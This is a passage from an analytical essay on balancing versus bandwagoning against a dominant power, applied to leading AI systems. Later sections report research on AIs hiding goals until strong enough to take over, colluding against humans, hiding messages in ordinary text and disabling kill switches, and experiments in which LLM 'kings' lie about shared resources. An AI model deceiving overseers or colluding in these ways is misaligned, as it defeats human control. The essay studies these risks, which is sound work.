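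The middle player can still draw the weakest into the fight by attacking the strongest on its own. In the example with decisiveness at 8, the weakest can then expect 25 if it joins the attacker but only 8 if it sits out. It therefore joins, and the middle player, who can now expect 72, has a strong reason to attack. Polborn and Polborn find that such an attack benefits the middle player if decisiveness is high enough, for any three unequal players of whom none is stronger than the other two combined. A company or state in second place could thus force smaller ones into a coalition against the leader, though they would have good reason to resent it.

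One result is that once two players are fighting, the third never gains by bandwagoning (joining the stronger one). If it joins, it risks being on the losing side, and if its side wins, it is certain to face the strongest player next. If it sits out, the weaker player might win and be easier to beat. In the example, joining the strongest player is worth about 5, compared with 8 for sitting out. A sufficiently weak player always sits out.

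The strongest player can still profit from divisions among the others. When decisiveness is low, the middle player is sometimes willing to help the strongest remove the weakest, even though the two will fight afterwards. When decisiveness is between about 1.2 and 2, the strongest may attack a weaker player while the third stays out. Polborn and Polborn think this fits the end of the Second Roman Triumvirate, when Octavian removed Lepidus without Mark Antony intervening and then defeated Antony.

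But two players attacked by a third always defend themselves together if decisiveness is above 1. The strongest player always gains by fighting both if it has more than half of the power, and never does if it has less. Parties that would never trust each other enough to attack a leader may therefore still deter it, until it has more power than all of them combined.

The destruction caused by war can also put the weakest party at risk. In another of Polborn and Polborn's examples, the players hold 10, 40 and 50 per cent of the power, decisiveness is 2.2, and nobody attacks. But if fighting destroys part of the prize, most of all when the sides are evenly matched, the strongest player removes the weakest. The middle player allows it because a war between the two survivors would destroy too much for either to start one. If two leading AI powers could ruin each other, each might trust the other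 enough to let it remove smaller parties. That inference stretches a model of three people sharing power in one country, and Polborn and Polborn do not claim that the model settles questions about war between states.

### The leader's word

The models of juntas assume that nobody can bind their future conduct, and this applies to leaders too. A leader rewards its supporters because they are useful, and it needs them less as it gets further ahead. The reward b may then disappear, and since the case for giving in depends on b, this is the strongest objection to the idea that bandwagoning is rational.

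Suppose the four original parties accept the offer of 4 from a leader of strength 5, because joint resistance is worth only 3.9 to each of them (again assuming that bystanders gain nothing from a victory). If the leader's strength later reaches 10, resistance would succeed 14 per cent of the time and be worth 1.4 to each party, so the leader could cut the reward to 1.5 without provoking a revolt. At a strength of 20, it could cut the reward to 0.4. The parties should have compared the 3.9 they could expect from fighting early with a payment that starts at 4 and shrinks as the leader grows stronger. Fearon and Powell similarly explain wars between two countries by an expected shift in relative power, though Polborn and Polborn contrast those models with their own.

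The more a leader offers, the less a weaker party needs to trust it. If a broken promise leaves the party with 1, accepting an offer of 4 is better than resisting only if the party is about 97 per cent sure that the leader will keep its word. With an offer of 6, it needs to be only 58 per cent sure. But a leader gains more by breaking a generous promise, so weaker parties may be less likely to believe a larger offer.

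Distrust of the leader matters much less when resistance is nearly hopeless. Resisting a leader of strength 20 is worth 0.4, while a promise of 3 that the leader keeps one time in five is worth 0.6, assuming a broken promise is worth nothing. A party could therefore be right to give in even if it knows the leader will probably cheat it. A leader's unreliability is a reason to resist while resistance has a fair chance, so it delays bandwagoning more than it prevents it.

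Dictators offer a human comparison. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) describes them as notoriously untrustworthy allies who often consolidate power at the expense of their own supporters, including some who could push back. Polborn and Polborn give the example of Stalin, who first allied with Zinoviev and Kamenev to keep Trotsky from succeeding Lenin. When he broke with these two, Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky sided with him, and by 1930 he had driven all three from the leadership. Over the following decade, all six men died on his orders or killed themselves first.

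Many political scientists think that legislatures make a ruler's promises believable by giving insiders a secure share of power, but *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (2025) notes that empirical support for this claim remains limited. Paine models a further difficulty in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*. A share of power helps the opposition defend what the ruler has promised it, but also helps it attack the ruler. The ruler may therefore refuse to share power, even though the promises would not be believable without it.

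Even Stalin needed police and officials to carry out his orders. An AI that could do this work itself, or a state with such an AI, would depend less on supporters than any dictator has. The record of dictators may therefore make a dominant AI's promises look more reliable than they would be.

### Forethought's plan for middle powers

In 2026 the research organisation Forethought published a plan for middle powers, which are states with real resources but no frontier AI to match that of the United States or China. The plan is aimed at liberal democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence, and that this could make the United States so dominant that it produces, say, 99 per cent of world output. Forethought proposes that middle powers use the leverage they have now to get lasting guarantees, rather than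 try to catch up with models of their own.

Allied countries have leverage because the United States is competing with China. Nobody knows which of the two will build superintelligence first, and American data centres depend on chips and chipmaking equipment from these allies. Forethought wants them to support the United States in return for frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies get, with comparable access for their armed forces. If the United States refuses, Forethought thinks they should be willing to sell chips and equipment to China instead. It concedes that this threat is far outside what politicians would consider today, but sees no other credible alternative to dependence.

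This is hedging used as a bargaining tool, and it is a better basis for b than the leader's goodwill. But it only works for a time, because chips already delivered keep working after the supplier stops deliveries, and a country with superintelligence might soon learn to make its own. Buck-passing is also a problem, because a supplier that cut off the United States would face the retaliation alone, while every middle power would enjoy the better terms. One reader of the plan asked whether the middle powers would remain a bloc or each deal with Washington separately. If they split up, the United States could buy off the most important supplier and ignore the rest.

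Several of Forethought's other proposals aim to make a cut-off expensive:

- Middle powers could host secure data centres for AI companies in exchange for guaranteed access.
- Their businesses could adopt AI widely, so that the companies would lose large customers by cutting them off.
- Governments could buy large stakes in the companies once these are listed on the stock market.
- They could build factories, robots and batteries, which AI needs in order to produce physical goods.

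Forethought thinks access to AI alone might keep middle powers economically relevant. The makers of general-purpose technologies often capture only a small part of the value they create, and AI has to be combined with factories, workers and know-how that are mostly outside the United States. Forethought also wants middle powers to maintain the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, to give them more leverage in later bargaining over how superintelligence is built rather than for actual use.

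Its most direct answer to the commitment problem is a kill switch. At a late stage, allies would demand the means to destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew their access to AI. In the four-party example, a coalition with a strength of 4 has about a 4 per cent chance against a leader with a strength of 20, but a switch that could destroy four-fifths of the leader's strength would bring the chance back to 50 per cent. As the leader grew, the switch would have to destroy a larger share of its strength to preserve these odds, reaching nine-tenths at a strength of 40.

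Even keeping the share constant would be difficult, because the United States could build new data centres without switches, or a superintelligence could find a way to disable the old ones. Paine's difficulty also applies, since a switch that lets an ally defend its access also lets it extort further concessions, or cripple the United States in a crisis unrelated to AI. The United States is most likely to accept such a risk while it still badly needs chips and support. But Forethought expects the demand to be realistic only after the world has recognised what advanced AI means for national power, and the two periods may barely overlap.

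If the United States pulls far ahead anyway, Forethought wants middle powers to demand a pause or slowdown, and to demand that any superintelligence be built to refuse to attack other states or interfere with their sovereignty. It would still help the United States grow rich. Optimistically, the United States would give up little by agreeing, since conquering its allies isn't an important American goal. In return, they would keep trading with it and not attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war.

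Forethought has serious doubts about this. To bind the United States, the AI's refusal would have to survive any US attempt to get round it, including retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one, changing the law or bombing its data centres. Americans would have to hand over political and military power to an AI permanently, which many of them would find insane. Other countries would also have to verify that no combination of people and other AIs could overpower it. Forethought compares this to judging "who would win this civil war", which is much harder than checking a technical property of the system. It expects at best a gradual handover, with no clear point at which humans could no longer take back control.

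The arrangement also moves the problem of trust from the United States to the AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al.) points out that an AI with its own goals would have good reason to hide them and pretend to be aligned while it was weaker than humans, until it was strong enough to act. An AI could pass every test of whether it refuses to attack other states and still stop refusing later. A middle power would need confidence in the AI's values as well as in its hold over the American government.

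Forethought therefore advises middle powers to act now rather than wait for a final settlement. They should ask for published rules governing powerful AIs in the American government, it says, and argue that military AI should obey international law. These demands are more modest than a settlement and would leave the United States free to change its mind, but middle powers can make them while their leverage is greatest (a later section takes up agreements made before anyone knows who will lead). Forethought also lists reasons why empowering middle powers might be a mistake, including a higher risk of war and of races to develop dangerous technology, and it worries that alerting governments to superintelligence could bring it sooner.

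### Promises between AIs

Bengio and his co-authors argue that deals between people tend to last when no party can be sure of winning a conflict. Two countries that can destroy each other have a stable reason for peace until one finds a way to destroy the other with near certainty. A self-preserving AI would probably keep a deal with people only until it could take over. The parties don't have to be equally strong, however. By the co-authors' reasoning, negotiation ends when one side is nearly certain to win, so a coalition with a 30 per cent chance of victory still gives a leader a good reason to bargain.

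This assumes that only the threat of a fight makes anyone keep a promise, but advanced AIs might have other ways to trust each other. Two AIs might inspect each other's code to confirm what the other will do. They could also design a joint successor whose goals are a weighted mixture of their own, check it, and hand over their resources to it. In the junta of 20, 11, 7 and 3, the three weaker members could merge this way, and the 7 and the 3 would no longer have to fear the 11. Bengio and his co-authors think superintelligences may cooperate more easily than people because of faster communication, better decision theory or techniques for reading one another's internal workings. Copies of the same AI, or an AI and its improved successor, might not need a treaty if they have the same goals.

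People disagree about whether this would be good for humans. The hopeful view is that AIs whose goals conflict with human interests would usually have goals that conflict with each other's too, so people could play them off against one another. For example, a supervisor could reward one AI for reporting another's misconduct. AIs that cared at least partly about humans might also ally because of that shared concern. Engineers can make conspiracy difficult by giving an AI one short task at a time and wiping its memory after each, so that it never knows who is asking or whether anyone is watching.

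The opposing view is that the AIs would notice they could gain much more by dividing everything among themselves. Bengio and his co-authors say that collusion is rational whenever two AIs can better achieve their goals by working together at people's expense, and that nobody would have to program it. The AIs could hide messages in ordinary text. They could also negotiate with each other thousands of times for every conversation with a human, so if people made one of them an offer, another AI would soon make it a better one. If people can't check what an AI values, they can't verify its side of a treaty, and the AIs may have little reason to help.

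Suppose two AIs have 42 and 38 per cent of the power and humans have the other 20. The larger side always wins, as in the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin.

| Who can make binding promises | Likely alliance | Human share of power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None, because the weaker partner in any alliance would be removed next | 20% |
| Only the AIs, to each other | Both AIs against humans | 0% |
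| Everyone | One AI and the humans against the other AI | 32% or 34% |

If nobody can make binding promises, the AIs' distrust of each other protects humans. If only the AIs can, they unite, remove the humans and divide the power in proportion to their strength, with 52.5 per cent going to the stronger and 47.5 to the weaker. If humans can make binding promises too, either AI does better with them as its partner, as the hopeful view requires, because humans would take a smaller share than the other AI. The weaker AI would have 38 out of 58, or about 66 per cent, and the stronger one 42 out of 62, or about 68 per cent.

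Each view therefore depends on a different assumption about who can verify whose promises. The hopeful one requires people to check an AI's commitments nearly as well as other AIs can, while people are still strong enough to be worth recruiting. The pessimistic one requires AIs to verify each other's commitments, which is harder than it sounds. Reading another AI's code is of little use if that AI is running a different copy elsewhere, or if its developer can retrain it next week. AIs would face the same question that Forethought raised about a superintelligence bound to spare middle powers, namely who else could overrule it, and nobody has shown that they could answer it.

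More credible promises would not always help a coalition trying to check the leader either. The parties at 7 and 3 could trust the party at 11, but the leader could also buy off its opponents with believable offers.

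## Have weaker states and players resisted a leader or joined it?

In the fourth century BCE, the Athenian orator Demosthenes urged his city to defend the small state of Megalopolis against Sparta so that neither Sparta nor Thebes would become strong enough to threaten Athens. According to *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (Fiammenghi, 2011), many scholars regard this speech as the first explicit statement of balance-of-power theory, which holds that states oppose any state that threatens to dominate the others. Most of the evidence for the theory comes from wars on the European mainland, and the evidence from elsewhere looks much weaker.

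### Fear and profit

The political scientist Stephen Walt argues in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985) that states usually balance, meaning they ally against a dominant power rather than join it. He gives two reasons. First, a state that lets a potential hegemon grow too strong risks its own survival, since allying with the dominant power means trusting it to remain benevolent. Second, a state that joins the weaker alliance has more influence there because that alliance needs its help more.

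Walt, unlike Waltz, argues that states balance against threats rather than power alone. Wikisum's *The origins of alliances*, a reader's notes on Walt's 1987 book, explains that a threat also depends on the other state's distance and apparent intentions. A strong but distant state with modest aims may therefore provoke less opposition than a weaker neighbour that wants territory.

Walt accepts that some states bandwagon. Weak states are more likely to, because they add little to a coalition and the leader can easily punish them. States are also more likely to bandwagon if they have no allies within reach or believe that they can appease the leader. Finland, which lost two wars to the Soviet Union between 1939 and 1944, signed a treaty of friendship with it in 1948 and stayed out of NATO for the rest of the Cold War. In *Revisiting the Bandwagoning Hypothesis*, a statistical study of small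 states' alliances, Carter (2022) also links bandwagoning to domestic strife. Carter advises states that want to preserve the existing order to identify unstable weak states and help them before an aggressor gains them as allies.

Schweller objects to treating bandwagoning as a form of surrender. In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, he argues that states often join the stronger side to gain something, even when nobody is threatening them. Italy declared war on France and Britain in June 1940, when the French army was already collapsing, in the hope of a share of the spoils. Schweller calls such states jackals, because they follow a stronger predator to eat what it leaves. He adds that if states mostly balance, a local disturbance tends to correct itself and a prudent power can limit its commitments to places where its core interests are at stake, but if they mostly bandwagon, a small defeat can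 set off a chain of defections.

Walt and Schweller are partly talking about different states. Walt asks how states respond to a threat, and Schweller objects that this leaves out states that feel safe and see an opportunity. Both could be right about the states they have in mind, so counting alliances wouldn't settle their dispute unless the count also recorded what each state feared or wanted.

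A third position is that a very large lead discourages resistance. In the 1990s most commentators expected the American lead after the Cold War to be brief. According to *Unrest Assured* (2011), Charles Krauthammer wrote of a "unipolar moment" and Waltz expected other great powers to restore the balance soon. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American dominance would be both durable and peaceful. He reasoned that alliances take resources to run, so no state has good reason to start one against a large enough leader. He thought the main danger to this arrangement was that the United States would withdraw from world affairs.

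### Land powers and sea powers

Jack Levy and William Thompson tested the theory on European history from 1495 to 1999. They compared the leading land power's share of military resources with the alliances that other great powers formed against it. According to Fiammenghi, they found that the others tended to react once the leader had about a third of the military resources in the system. Levy and Thompson (2007) add in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* that great powers did not systematically balance against leading land powers below that share.

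A state with a third of the total strength is half as strong as all the others combined. So coalitions on the European mainland tended to form while they could still beat the leader by a wide margin, even if some states stayed out.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, report that the great powers allied against the leading naval power much less often than against the leading land power. As naval strength became more concentrated, these coalitions became fewer and smaller, and alliances with the leader were more frequent and larger than alliances against it. Levy and Thompson argue that a sea power is more interested in access to markets than in taking territory from other great powers, so its growth alarms them less.

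Fiammenghi doubts the naval evidence because it counts Portugal and the Netherlands as leading powers. Neither was close to dominating anyone in Europe, so he finds it odd to expect coalitions against them. His objection may explain why weak naval leaders met little opposition, but not why stronger ones met even less.

A more serious difficulty is that a count of alliances with the naval leader would include some that were really acts of balancing. Britain was the strongest naval power for much of the period and repeatedly helped other states fight the strongest land power. When Austria, Prussia and Russia allied with Britain against Napoleon, they were siding with the leader at sea and resisting the leader on land. Fiammenghi describes how freely Britain changed partners, restraining Russia with French help in the 1830s and France with Russian help in 1840, and later joining both against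 Germany. Other states could accept Britain's help because its army was too small to conquer any of them.

### Beyond Europe

Balance-of-power theory grew out of European history, so successful coalitions there are a poor test of whether it holds in general. In 2007 Wohlforth and several co-authors published eight case studies of earlier and non-European systems, covering more than 2,000 years, and concluded that balancing is not a universal law and that lopsided systems have been roughly as common as balanced ones. In their cases, Assyria, Rome, the Maurya empire in India and Qin in China all overcame the states around them.

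Where threatened states failed to stop a conqueror, it was partly because each preferred that others do the fighting, and partly because it was often unclear until late which power was the real danger. The outcome also depended on whether the conqueror could govern what it took. One that could tax and recruit in conquered provinces grew stronger with each victory, while one that could not soon overextended itself.

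The Greek resistance to Persia was more successful, although most Greek cities took no part. The monument to the victory in 479 BCE lists only 31 of several hundred cities. Thebes fought on the Persian side, and others stayed neutral or submitted. Judged by the number of cities, this would look like bandwagoning or buck-passing, but Athens, Sparta and their partners had enough ships and soldiers to win. Fiammenghi makes the same point about Napoleon's wars. Many small states joined France, and Austria fought it almost alone in 1809, but the choices of Denmark or Saxony mattered little compared with those of Austria, Britain and Russia.

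### Qin and its six rivals

China had seven major states in the fourth century BCE. Mountains and a fortified pass protected Qin, the westernmost, and reforms that began in 356 BCE let it register, tax and conscript its population more thoroughly. Diplomats from the other six states (Wei, Zhao, Han, Chu, Yan and Qi) argued over two policies. A "vertical" alliance would join the states from north to south against Qin, while a "horizontal" one was a separate deal between Qin and a state to its east.

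| Years (BCE) | Event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 318–317 | Wei, Zhao, Han, Chu and Yan agree to attack Qin | Chu and Yan do little, and Qin defeats the other three |
| 313–312 | Qin offers Chu land to break with Qi | Chu breaks with Qi, doesn't get the land, attacks Qin and loses |
| 298–296 | Qi, Han and Wei attack Qin | They force the pass, and Qin gives back some territory |
| 284 | Yan, Zhao, Han, Wei and Qin attack Qi | Qi loses nearly all its cities and never regains its former strength |
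| 260–257 | Qin destroys Zhao's main army and besieges its capital | Wei and Chu send troops and break the siege |
| 247 | Five states attack Qin under a general from Wei | They drive Qin back to the pass |
| 241 | Five states attack Qin again | They retreat, and part of the army attacks Qi instead |
| 230–221 | Qin conquers the six states in turn | No broad alliance forms |

The six states once had a chance against Qin. A coalition beat Qin in the field in 296 BC, and another did in 247 BC, but neither held together long enough to weaken it permanently. After its defeat in 247, Qin paid people at Wei's court to spread a rumour that the victorious general wanted the throne, and the king of Wei dismissed him.

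A leading state's promises could be unreliable, as Chu found in 313 BC. Zhang Yi, Qin's chief minister, offered Chu a territory of 600 li (a li was about 400 metres) if it abandoned its alliance with Qi. Once Chu had broken with Qi, he said that he had promised only six. Chu had lost its most useful ally and had to fight Qin without it. Chu still made further agreements with Qin in later years because by then it had few better choices.

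Qi left the fighting against Qin to other states. When Zhao ran short of food in its war with Qin, it asked Qi for grain. An adviser told the king of Qi that Zhao shielded his country as lips protect the teeth, but the king refused. Qin befriended distant states while attacking its neighbours, and Qi, on the east coast, was the most distant. Qi stayed at peace for about forty years while its chief minister took Qin's money. In 221 BC it became the last of the six states to fall, surrendering almost without a fight.

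For part of this time, it was also unclear which state the six should resist. In the 280s Qi looked at least as dangerous as Qin because it had just annexed the state of Song. The coalition of 284, which included Qin's own troops, fought Qi both to balance against it and to take its land. Its victory removed the only eastern state that might have matched Qin alone. A coalition that defeats one leader can therefore help a later one become dominant.

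Most of these details come from Sima Qian, who wrote more than a century after the conquest. He relied partly on collections of persuasive speeches, so the private conversations may be invented, and he seems to have misdated some of the diplomacy. The sequence of wars is more reliable. There is no good series of army sizes for the seven states, so Qin's share of the total when coalitions stopped forming is unknown. But the coalitions of 247 and 241 were as broad as that of 318, even though Qin was far stronger by then. Opposition came in bursts, often after a Qin victory, rather than fading gradually as Qin grew, and it broke up when one member got a separate offer or became too afraid to continue.

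### Three players and a board game

Historical cases differ in so many ways that it's hard to isolate the effect of the leader's strength. In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow simplified the problem to three people, called A, B and C here from strongest to weakest. He assumed that each wants to control as many of the others as possible and that allies add their strengths. He predicted that no coalition would form if A is stronger than B and C combined, since B and C can't win together and A needs no help. If B and C together are stronger than A, he expected C to ally with either A or B. B would want C as a partner, because an alliance with A would leave B under A's control.

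The psychologists Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested these predictions in 1957 with 30 groups of three male students, who played a simplified version of pachisi. Each player drew a counter with a weight on it. The experimenter threw one die for everybody, and each player moved forward by the number thrown times his weight, so the heaviest counter was certain to win if nobody formed an alliance. At any point two players could combine their weights and agree on how to divide the 100-point prize. Every group played each pattern of weights three times, for 90 games per pattern.

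| Weights | Strongest player's share of total weight | The two weaker players ally | The strongest allies with a weaker player | No alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2 | 43% | 64 games | 25 games | 1 game |
| 4, 3, 2 | 44% | 59 games | 29 games | 2 games |
| 4, 2, 1 | 57% | 8 games | 22 games | 60 games |
| 3, 1, 1 | 60% | 7 games | 21 games | 62 games |

The two weaker players allied in about two-thirds of the games when they could win together, and in fewer than one in ten when they could not. When all three players had equal weights, some pair formed in 80 of the 90 games, so any given player faced the other two in about 30 per cent of games on average. Opposition to a particular player therefore rose from about 30 per cent of games when that player had a third of the total weight to about 70 per cent when it had 43 per cent of the weight, and fell below 10 per cent once it had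 more than half.

This is the clearest example of resistance that rises with the lead and then collapses, but fear of the leader probably did not cause the rise. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, any pair beats the third player, so the extra weight gives the strongest player no real advantage in bargaining. William Gamson, another sociologist, suggested in 1961 that people expect to divide a prize in proportion to what they contribute. The player with 2 would then get 33 points by allying with the strongest player and 40 by allying with the middle one. The middle player would get 43 points with the strongest and 60 with the weakest. The two weaker players choose each other because each takes a smaller share than the strongest player would. This is balancing for profit, which neither Walt's account nor Schweller's emphasises.

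Harold Kelley and John Arrowood argued in 1960 that Vinacke and Arkoff's players had overestimated how much the weights mattered. Kelley and Arrowood had groups play repeatedly with one pattern of weights, and the preference for the weaker partner declined as players learned that any pair would win. If weaker parties also overestimate how much a leader's extra strength matters, they may be readier to combine against it at first.

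In nearly a quarter of the games with a dominant player, that player shared the prize with somebody even though they were certain to win alone. The students played many games together, so they may have been returning favours or being polite. A dominant AI need not have either motive. The rules also partly explain the collapse of alliances between the two weaker players, since the stronger side always won and the two had no chance even together.

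### One curve for all the cases

Fiammenghi tries to explain why states sometimes resist a leader and sometimes join it. He plots a state's security, meaning its chance of survival, against its share of power. At first, more power makes a state safer because it attracts allies and deters enemies, who consider the threat too small to justify the effort of coordinating. Past a first threshold, its security begins to fall. Its allies already feel protected from their enemies, so they gain little from its added strength and start to worry about how much control it has over them. Some leave, which encourages its rivals, and neutral states decide that it is time to choose a side. Past a second threshold, no coalition can win, so the others join the leader and it becomes safe again.

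The curve has the same shape as in the model, where the leader's threat at first outweighs the futility of resisting it, but the futility later outweighs the threat. It also includes a source of opposition that the model left out, the leader's own partners, who may desert it. For example, a small developer that lent the leading AI its servers in return for protection might want them back if the original danger had passed and the leading AI now worried it more.

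Fiammenghi takes his first threshold, about a third of the system's military resources, from Levy and Thompson's European data. His second threshold has less support, and he does not test it. In principle it should be 50 per cent, the share at which the leader equals everyone else combined. He lowers it to about 45 per cent because alliances burden their members, and notes that Thompson had used this figure to describe a nearly unipolar system. In the earlier example of four parties, a 45 per cent share corresponds to a leader of strength 3.3, a little over half of the 6.1 at which a fully united coalition would give up.

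The United States after 1991 is his main modern example of a leader beyond the second threshold. He thinks that countries such as China, Iran and Russia disliked American primacy but lacked the means to challenge it, while others benefited from it and didn't mind. But the United States is also the leading sea power, and oceans separate it from the other great powers. Levy and Thompson's findings on naval powers would predict little balancing against it even if a coalition could have won. We therefore can't tell from this case whether other states thought resistance was hopeless or unnecessary.

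The Napoleonic wars fit the curve only if France moved along it in both directions, which Fiammenghi allows. France was at its strongest between 1807 and 1812, when Austria and then Russia faced it with little help on land. Most of the great powers united against it in 1813, after Napoleon had lost most of an army in Russia, so the largest coalition formed against a leader that had just become weaker. Some states had presumably wanted to resist for years but waited until a public defeat showed that resistance might work.

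Fiammenghi complains that realist scholars can explain any outcome, because one version of their theory predicts balancing and another predicts lasting hegemony. His curve has the same weakness unless researchers fix the thresholds before looking at the cases. If they can move the second threshold afterwards, they can call any leader that meets no coalition too strong to resist. The first half of the curve has reasonable support, at least for land powers in Europe. The second half rests on a laboratory game whose rules make the result almost inevitable, the ambiguous case of one superpower, and conquests such as Qin's in which opposition was uneven throughout and stopped only near the end.

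### From states to AI

A leading AI company resembles a sea power more than a land power. It sells access to a service and wants customers more than territory, and if the naval record is a guide, a larger lead would bring it more partners. But Britain's navy could not occupy an inland capital like Vienna, while a leading AI may be connected to the same networks as the systems its partners depend on. After years of behaving like a trading power, it could have the reach of a land power with troops already inside its partners' borders. Walt's emphasis on intentions helps little here, because an AI may hide its own.

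How quickly a leader pulls ahead matters at least as much as how far. Qin needed 135 years from the start of its reforms to the final conquest, which gave its rivals time to form a coalition, quarrel and try again. Fiammenghi expects balancing to fail if a leader rises too quickly for opposition to organise, and he partly explains the lack of a coalition against the United States this way. The Soviet Union had roughly balanced American power for decades. When it unexpectedly collapsed, other states found themselves far behind without having had a period when the United States was alarming but could still be beaten. An AI leader could gain its position just as abruptly, through one successful training method or the failure of its only close competitor. The weaker parties would then miss the stage at which states have usually resisted. AIs might negotiate a coalition faster than human diplomats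 could, but the governments and companies in it would still have to approve the terms.

Copying can help a leader or its rivals. Shang Yang had worked in Wei before he moved to Qin, and his reforms in Qin drew on earlier ones in Wei, but Qin took decades to turn them into military strength. A rival that stole the files of a trained AI could run the same system as soon as it had enough hardware, so a lead in capability could disappear faster than any lead between states. A leading AI with spare hardware could run more copies of itself. If the copies stayed loyal to one another, they could do the work of governors and tax collectors, whose scarcity often limited how far an ancient empire could grow.

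European states could also recover from defeat. Austria lost to France in 1797, 1801, 1805 and 1809, but still joined the coalition that beat Napoleon in 1813. The students in Vinacke and Arkoff's experiment likewise started each game with new counters. Qin's rivals lost their kings and armies for good, and the losers in a conflict with a dominant AI might also have no second chance. A developer that had lost only customers could rebuild, as Austria did, but it could not recover an AI if the winner had deleted every copy.

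## Do today's AI systems resist a stronger party or side with it?

AI systems could influence a coalition against a dominant AI by advising its member governments or by being members themselves. Researchers have run experiments on both roles, mostly using simple games or short written scenarios.

### Advice to governments

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, gave seven language models 100 alliance scenarios written by experts. Each scenario asked what a state should do about another power and offered two answers. One was always balancing, and the other was bandwagoning in 36 scenarios, seeking more power in 33 and buck-passing in 31. The models dated from 2024 and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Developers have replaced them several times since, so the results are out of date.

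All seven models recommended balancing more than 70 per cent of the time. Mixtral 8x22B did so more than 78 per cent of the time, 8.6 percentage points more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the differences between models were not statistically significant. Qwen2 72B recommended seeking more power more often than any other model, but in only 6.7 per cent of all answers, or about a fifth of the scenarios that offered that option.

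The overall rate is a weaker measure of bandwagoning than it seems, because it pools all three comparisons and only 36 of the 100 scenarios included a bandwagoning option. A model that balanced in only a fifth of those 36 but in all of the other 64 would still score 71 per cent. The advice also varied with the country receiving it. When advising Russia, three of the seven models recommended bandwagoning more often than any other alternative to balancing, but none did when advising Britain.

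In the example Jensen and colleagues print, one great power dominates the world and a rising state challenges it. A neighbour of the rising state must decide whether to support the challenger or balance against it. Balancing preserves the existing order, so a model that recommends it is in effect siding with the stronger power. The high rate of balancing recommendations may partly reflect a preference for the status quo, or for the word "balance", which appears in the answer.

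The scenarios also included no option to hedge. In the part of the benchmark on intervention abroad, every model chose the most forceful response less often when a moderate one was available. A government asking about a dominant AI would probably have a moderate option too, such as buying services from both leaders, and the models might well choose it.

Jensen and colleagues kept most of the scenarios private so that they could rerun the test on newer models. In a rerun, they could also sort the answers by the relative strength of the two countries, since the pairs range from Britain and France to the United States and Mexico. That would show whether the models recommend resistance less often as the gap widens. It wouldn't show what an AI does when it is itself the weaker party, because a model that advises Japan to resist China loses nothing if the advice is bad.

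### Bosses and kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) put language models in the weaker position. Four copies of one model share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. In each round they take money out, and whatever remains doubles, up to $120. They can take $15 each per round, $60 in total, without shrinking the pool, but it collapses if less than $12 is left.

In the equal version, each agent can take up to $30 a round. A "boss" has the same limit but moves last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also moves last and can take everything that remains. In a fourth version, the king tells the others the size of the pool and can lie about it. Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models. The share of runs in which the pool survived all 12 rounds was 35 per cent lower under a boss than in the equal version, 73 per cent lower under a king and 87 per cent lower under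 a king who could lie.

The table gives the results for six of the models. An agent overdraws when it takes more than a quarter of what the group can sustainably take that round.

| Model | Weaker agents' turns spent overdrawing, under a boss | The same, under a king | Rounds the pool lasted under a boss | The same, under a king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 1% | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5 | 8% | 64% | 12.0 | 3.8 |
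| o3 | 38% | 68% | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 50% | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| o4-mini | 66% | 100% | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 0% | 4.4 | 1.0 |

In four of the six models, the weaker agents overdrew more often under the more powerful leader. The agents could not talk, punish the leader or combine against it. They could only leave money in the pool or take it first, like depositors in a bank run, so by overdrawing they were neither resisting the leader nor siding with it.

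GPT-5 changed the most. Human raters judged that 90 per cent of a small sample of its explanations showed concern for the group when it worked under a boss, but only 35 per cent did when it lived under a king. Borah describes a "defeatist logic" in which cooperation is futile if the king is unconstrained. This resembles the argument that a large lead makes resistance pointless, but GPT-5 had given up on protecting the pool and never had a chance to resist.

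Some of the kings' behaviour bears on whether a leader's restraint can last. GPT-4o's king took about $15 a round through round 11 and about $75 in round 12, explaining that it no longer needed to consider sustainability. The six kings in the table lied about the pool in 108 of the 115 rounds in which they could.

To test whether the models were acting out stories about greedy kings, Borah reran the king version with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini under neutral names such as "Agent D". The results barely changed, so the labels are an unlikely explanation, though the models were still playing for imaginary dollars.

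### Managers and elections

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, gave the weaker agents a way to remove the leader. Five agents each receive 20 tokens a round and choose how many to put into a common fund, which is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. An agent gets back only 0.32 of each token it contributes, so a selfish agent contributes nothing. The leader can spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment, and each one takes three from the target, so an agent can lose more than the 20 tokens it receives that round. Seyedin and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3, with two to five runs of each set-up.

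Groups of Grok agents contributed in 16 per cent of turns without a manager and in 100 per cent with one. With a manager, Qwen Plus went from never contributing to contributing in 56 to 76 per cent of turns, though it still broke many of its promises. Seyedin and colleagues attribute these increases to the manager's power to punish, but the groups with managers could also exchange messages, while the groups they were compared with could not. In a separate test with messages and no manager, Grok contributed in 95 per cent of turns and Qwen in 62 per cent, so messaging may account for most of the change. Contributing also made the whole group richer, so an agent that obeyed the manager was not helping it against anyone.

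The agents voted for a manager every five rounds. Groups whose agents all used the same model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. Incumbents won without unanimous support, since they could vote for themselves and the other votes were split among several challengers. With five voters, two votes are enough to win if the other three go to different candidates. The agents could have used private messages to agree on a challenger, but they rarely unseated a manager.

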